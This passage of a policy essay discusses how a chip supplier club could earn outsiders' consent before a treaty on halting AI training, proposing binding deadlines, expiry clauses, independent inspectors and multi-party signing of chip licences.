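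It is probably better to divide the work between a supplier club and a treaty. The club can begin immediately on tasks that require little of outsiders, such as registering new chips and fitting them with security modules. The power to order a halt should wait for the treaty if there is any time at all, because outsiders' consent matters most for that decision. If a disaster came before the treaty was ready, the club would have to act with whatever acceptance it had earned by then.

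### What a founding club would have to promise

Later members would have the most reason to accept a club's founding if the club had already made binding commitments on the issues where other clubs disappointed outsiders.

The supplier club would have to give states that did not found it a vote by a fixed date. It could commit to opening a treaty conference within, say, two years, and to letting the conference change any of the club's rules, including who sits on the governing council. The founders might keep a veto over halt orders, but not over changes to the budget, the inspectorate or the appeals procedure.

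The club would also need an expiry date that it could not extend alone. The task force had a time-limited mandate for three decades, which its members kept renewing until they made it permanent in 2019. *When the FATF comes calling* (2024), a journal editorial, says that it "acquired a life of its own". The founders of a chip club could agree that its special export conditions would lapse unless a majority of the countries subject to them voted to continue. Buyers would have reason to believe in this commitment because it would be a real sacrifice for the founders.

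Countries that followed the rules should be able to buy chips without joining the club, as compliant non-parties could trade under the Montreal Protocol. The club would have to publish the standard and let somebody other than a supplier government decide who had met it. Poorer countries would also need help with the cost of meeting it.

Finally, inspectors chosen partly by outsiders would need to verify that the founders had switched off their own chips first, as promised. If the founders kept training while everyone else stopped, no later vote could make up for it.

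Promises like these are easy to break once the club has what it wants. Buterin's signatures could make them more credible. If countries outside the club appointed one of the three signing bodies, that body could refuse to sign when the founders missed the date for the treaty conference, and the founders' own data centres would shut down along with the rest. The United States would be unlikely to grant such a strong guarantee. A milder version would let the outsiders' body block only new export licences, which would cost the suppliers money without giving anyone the power to shut down their hospitals.
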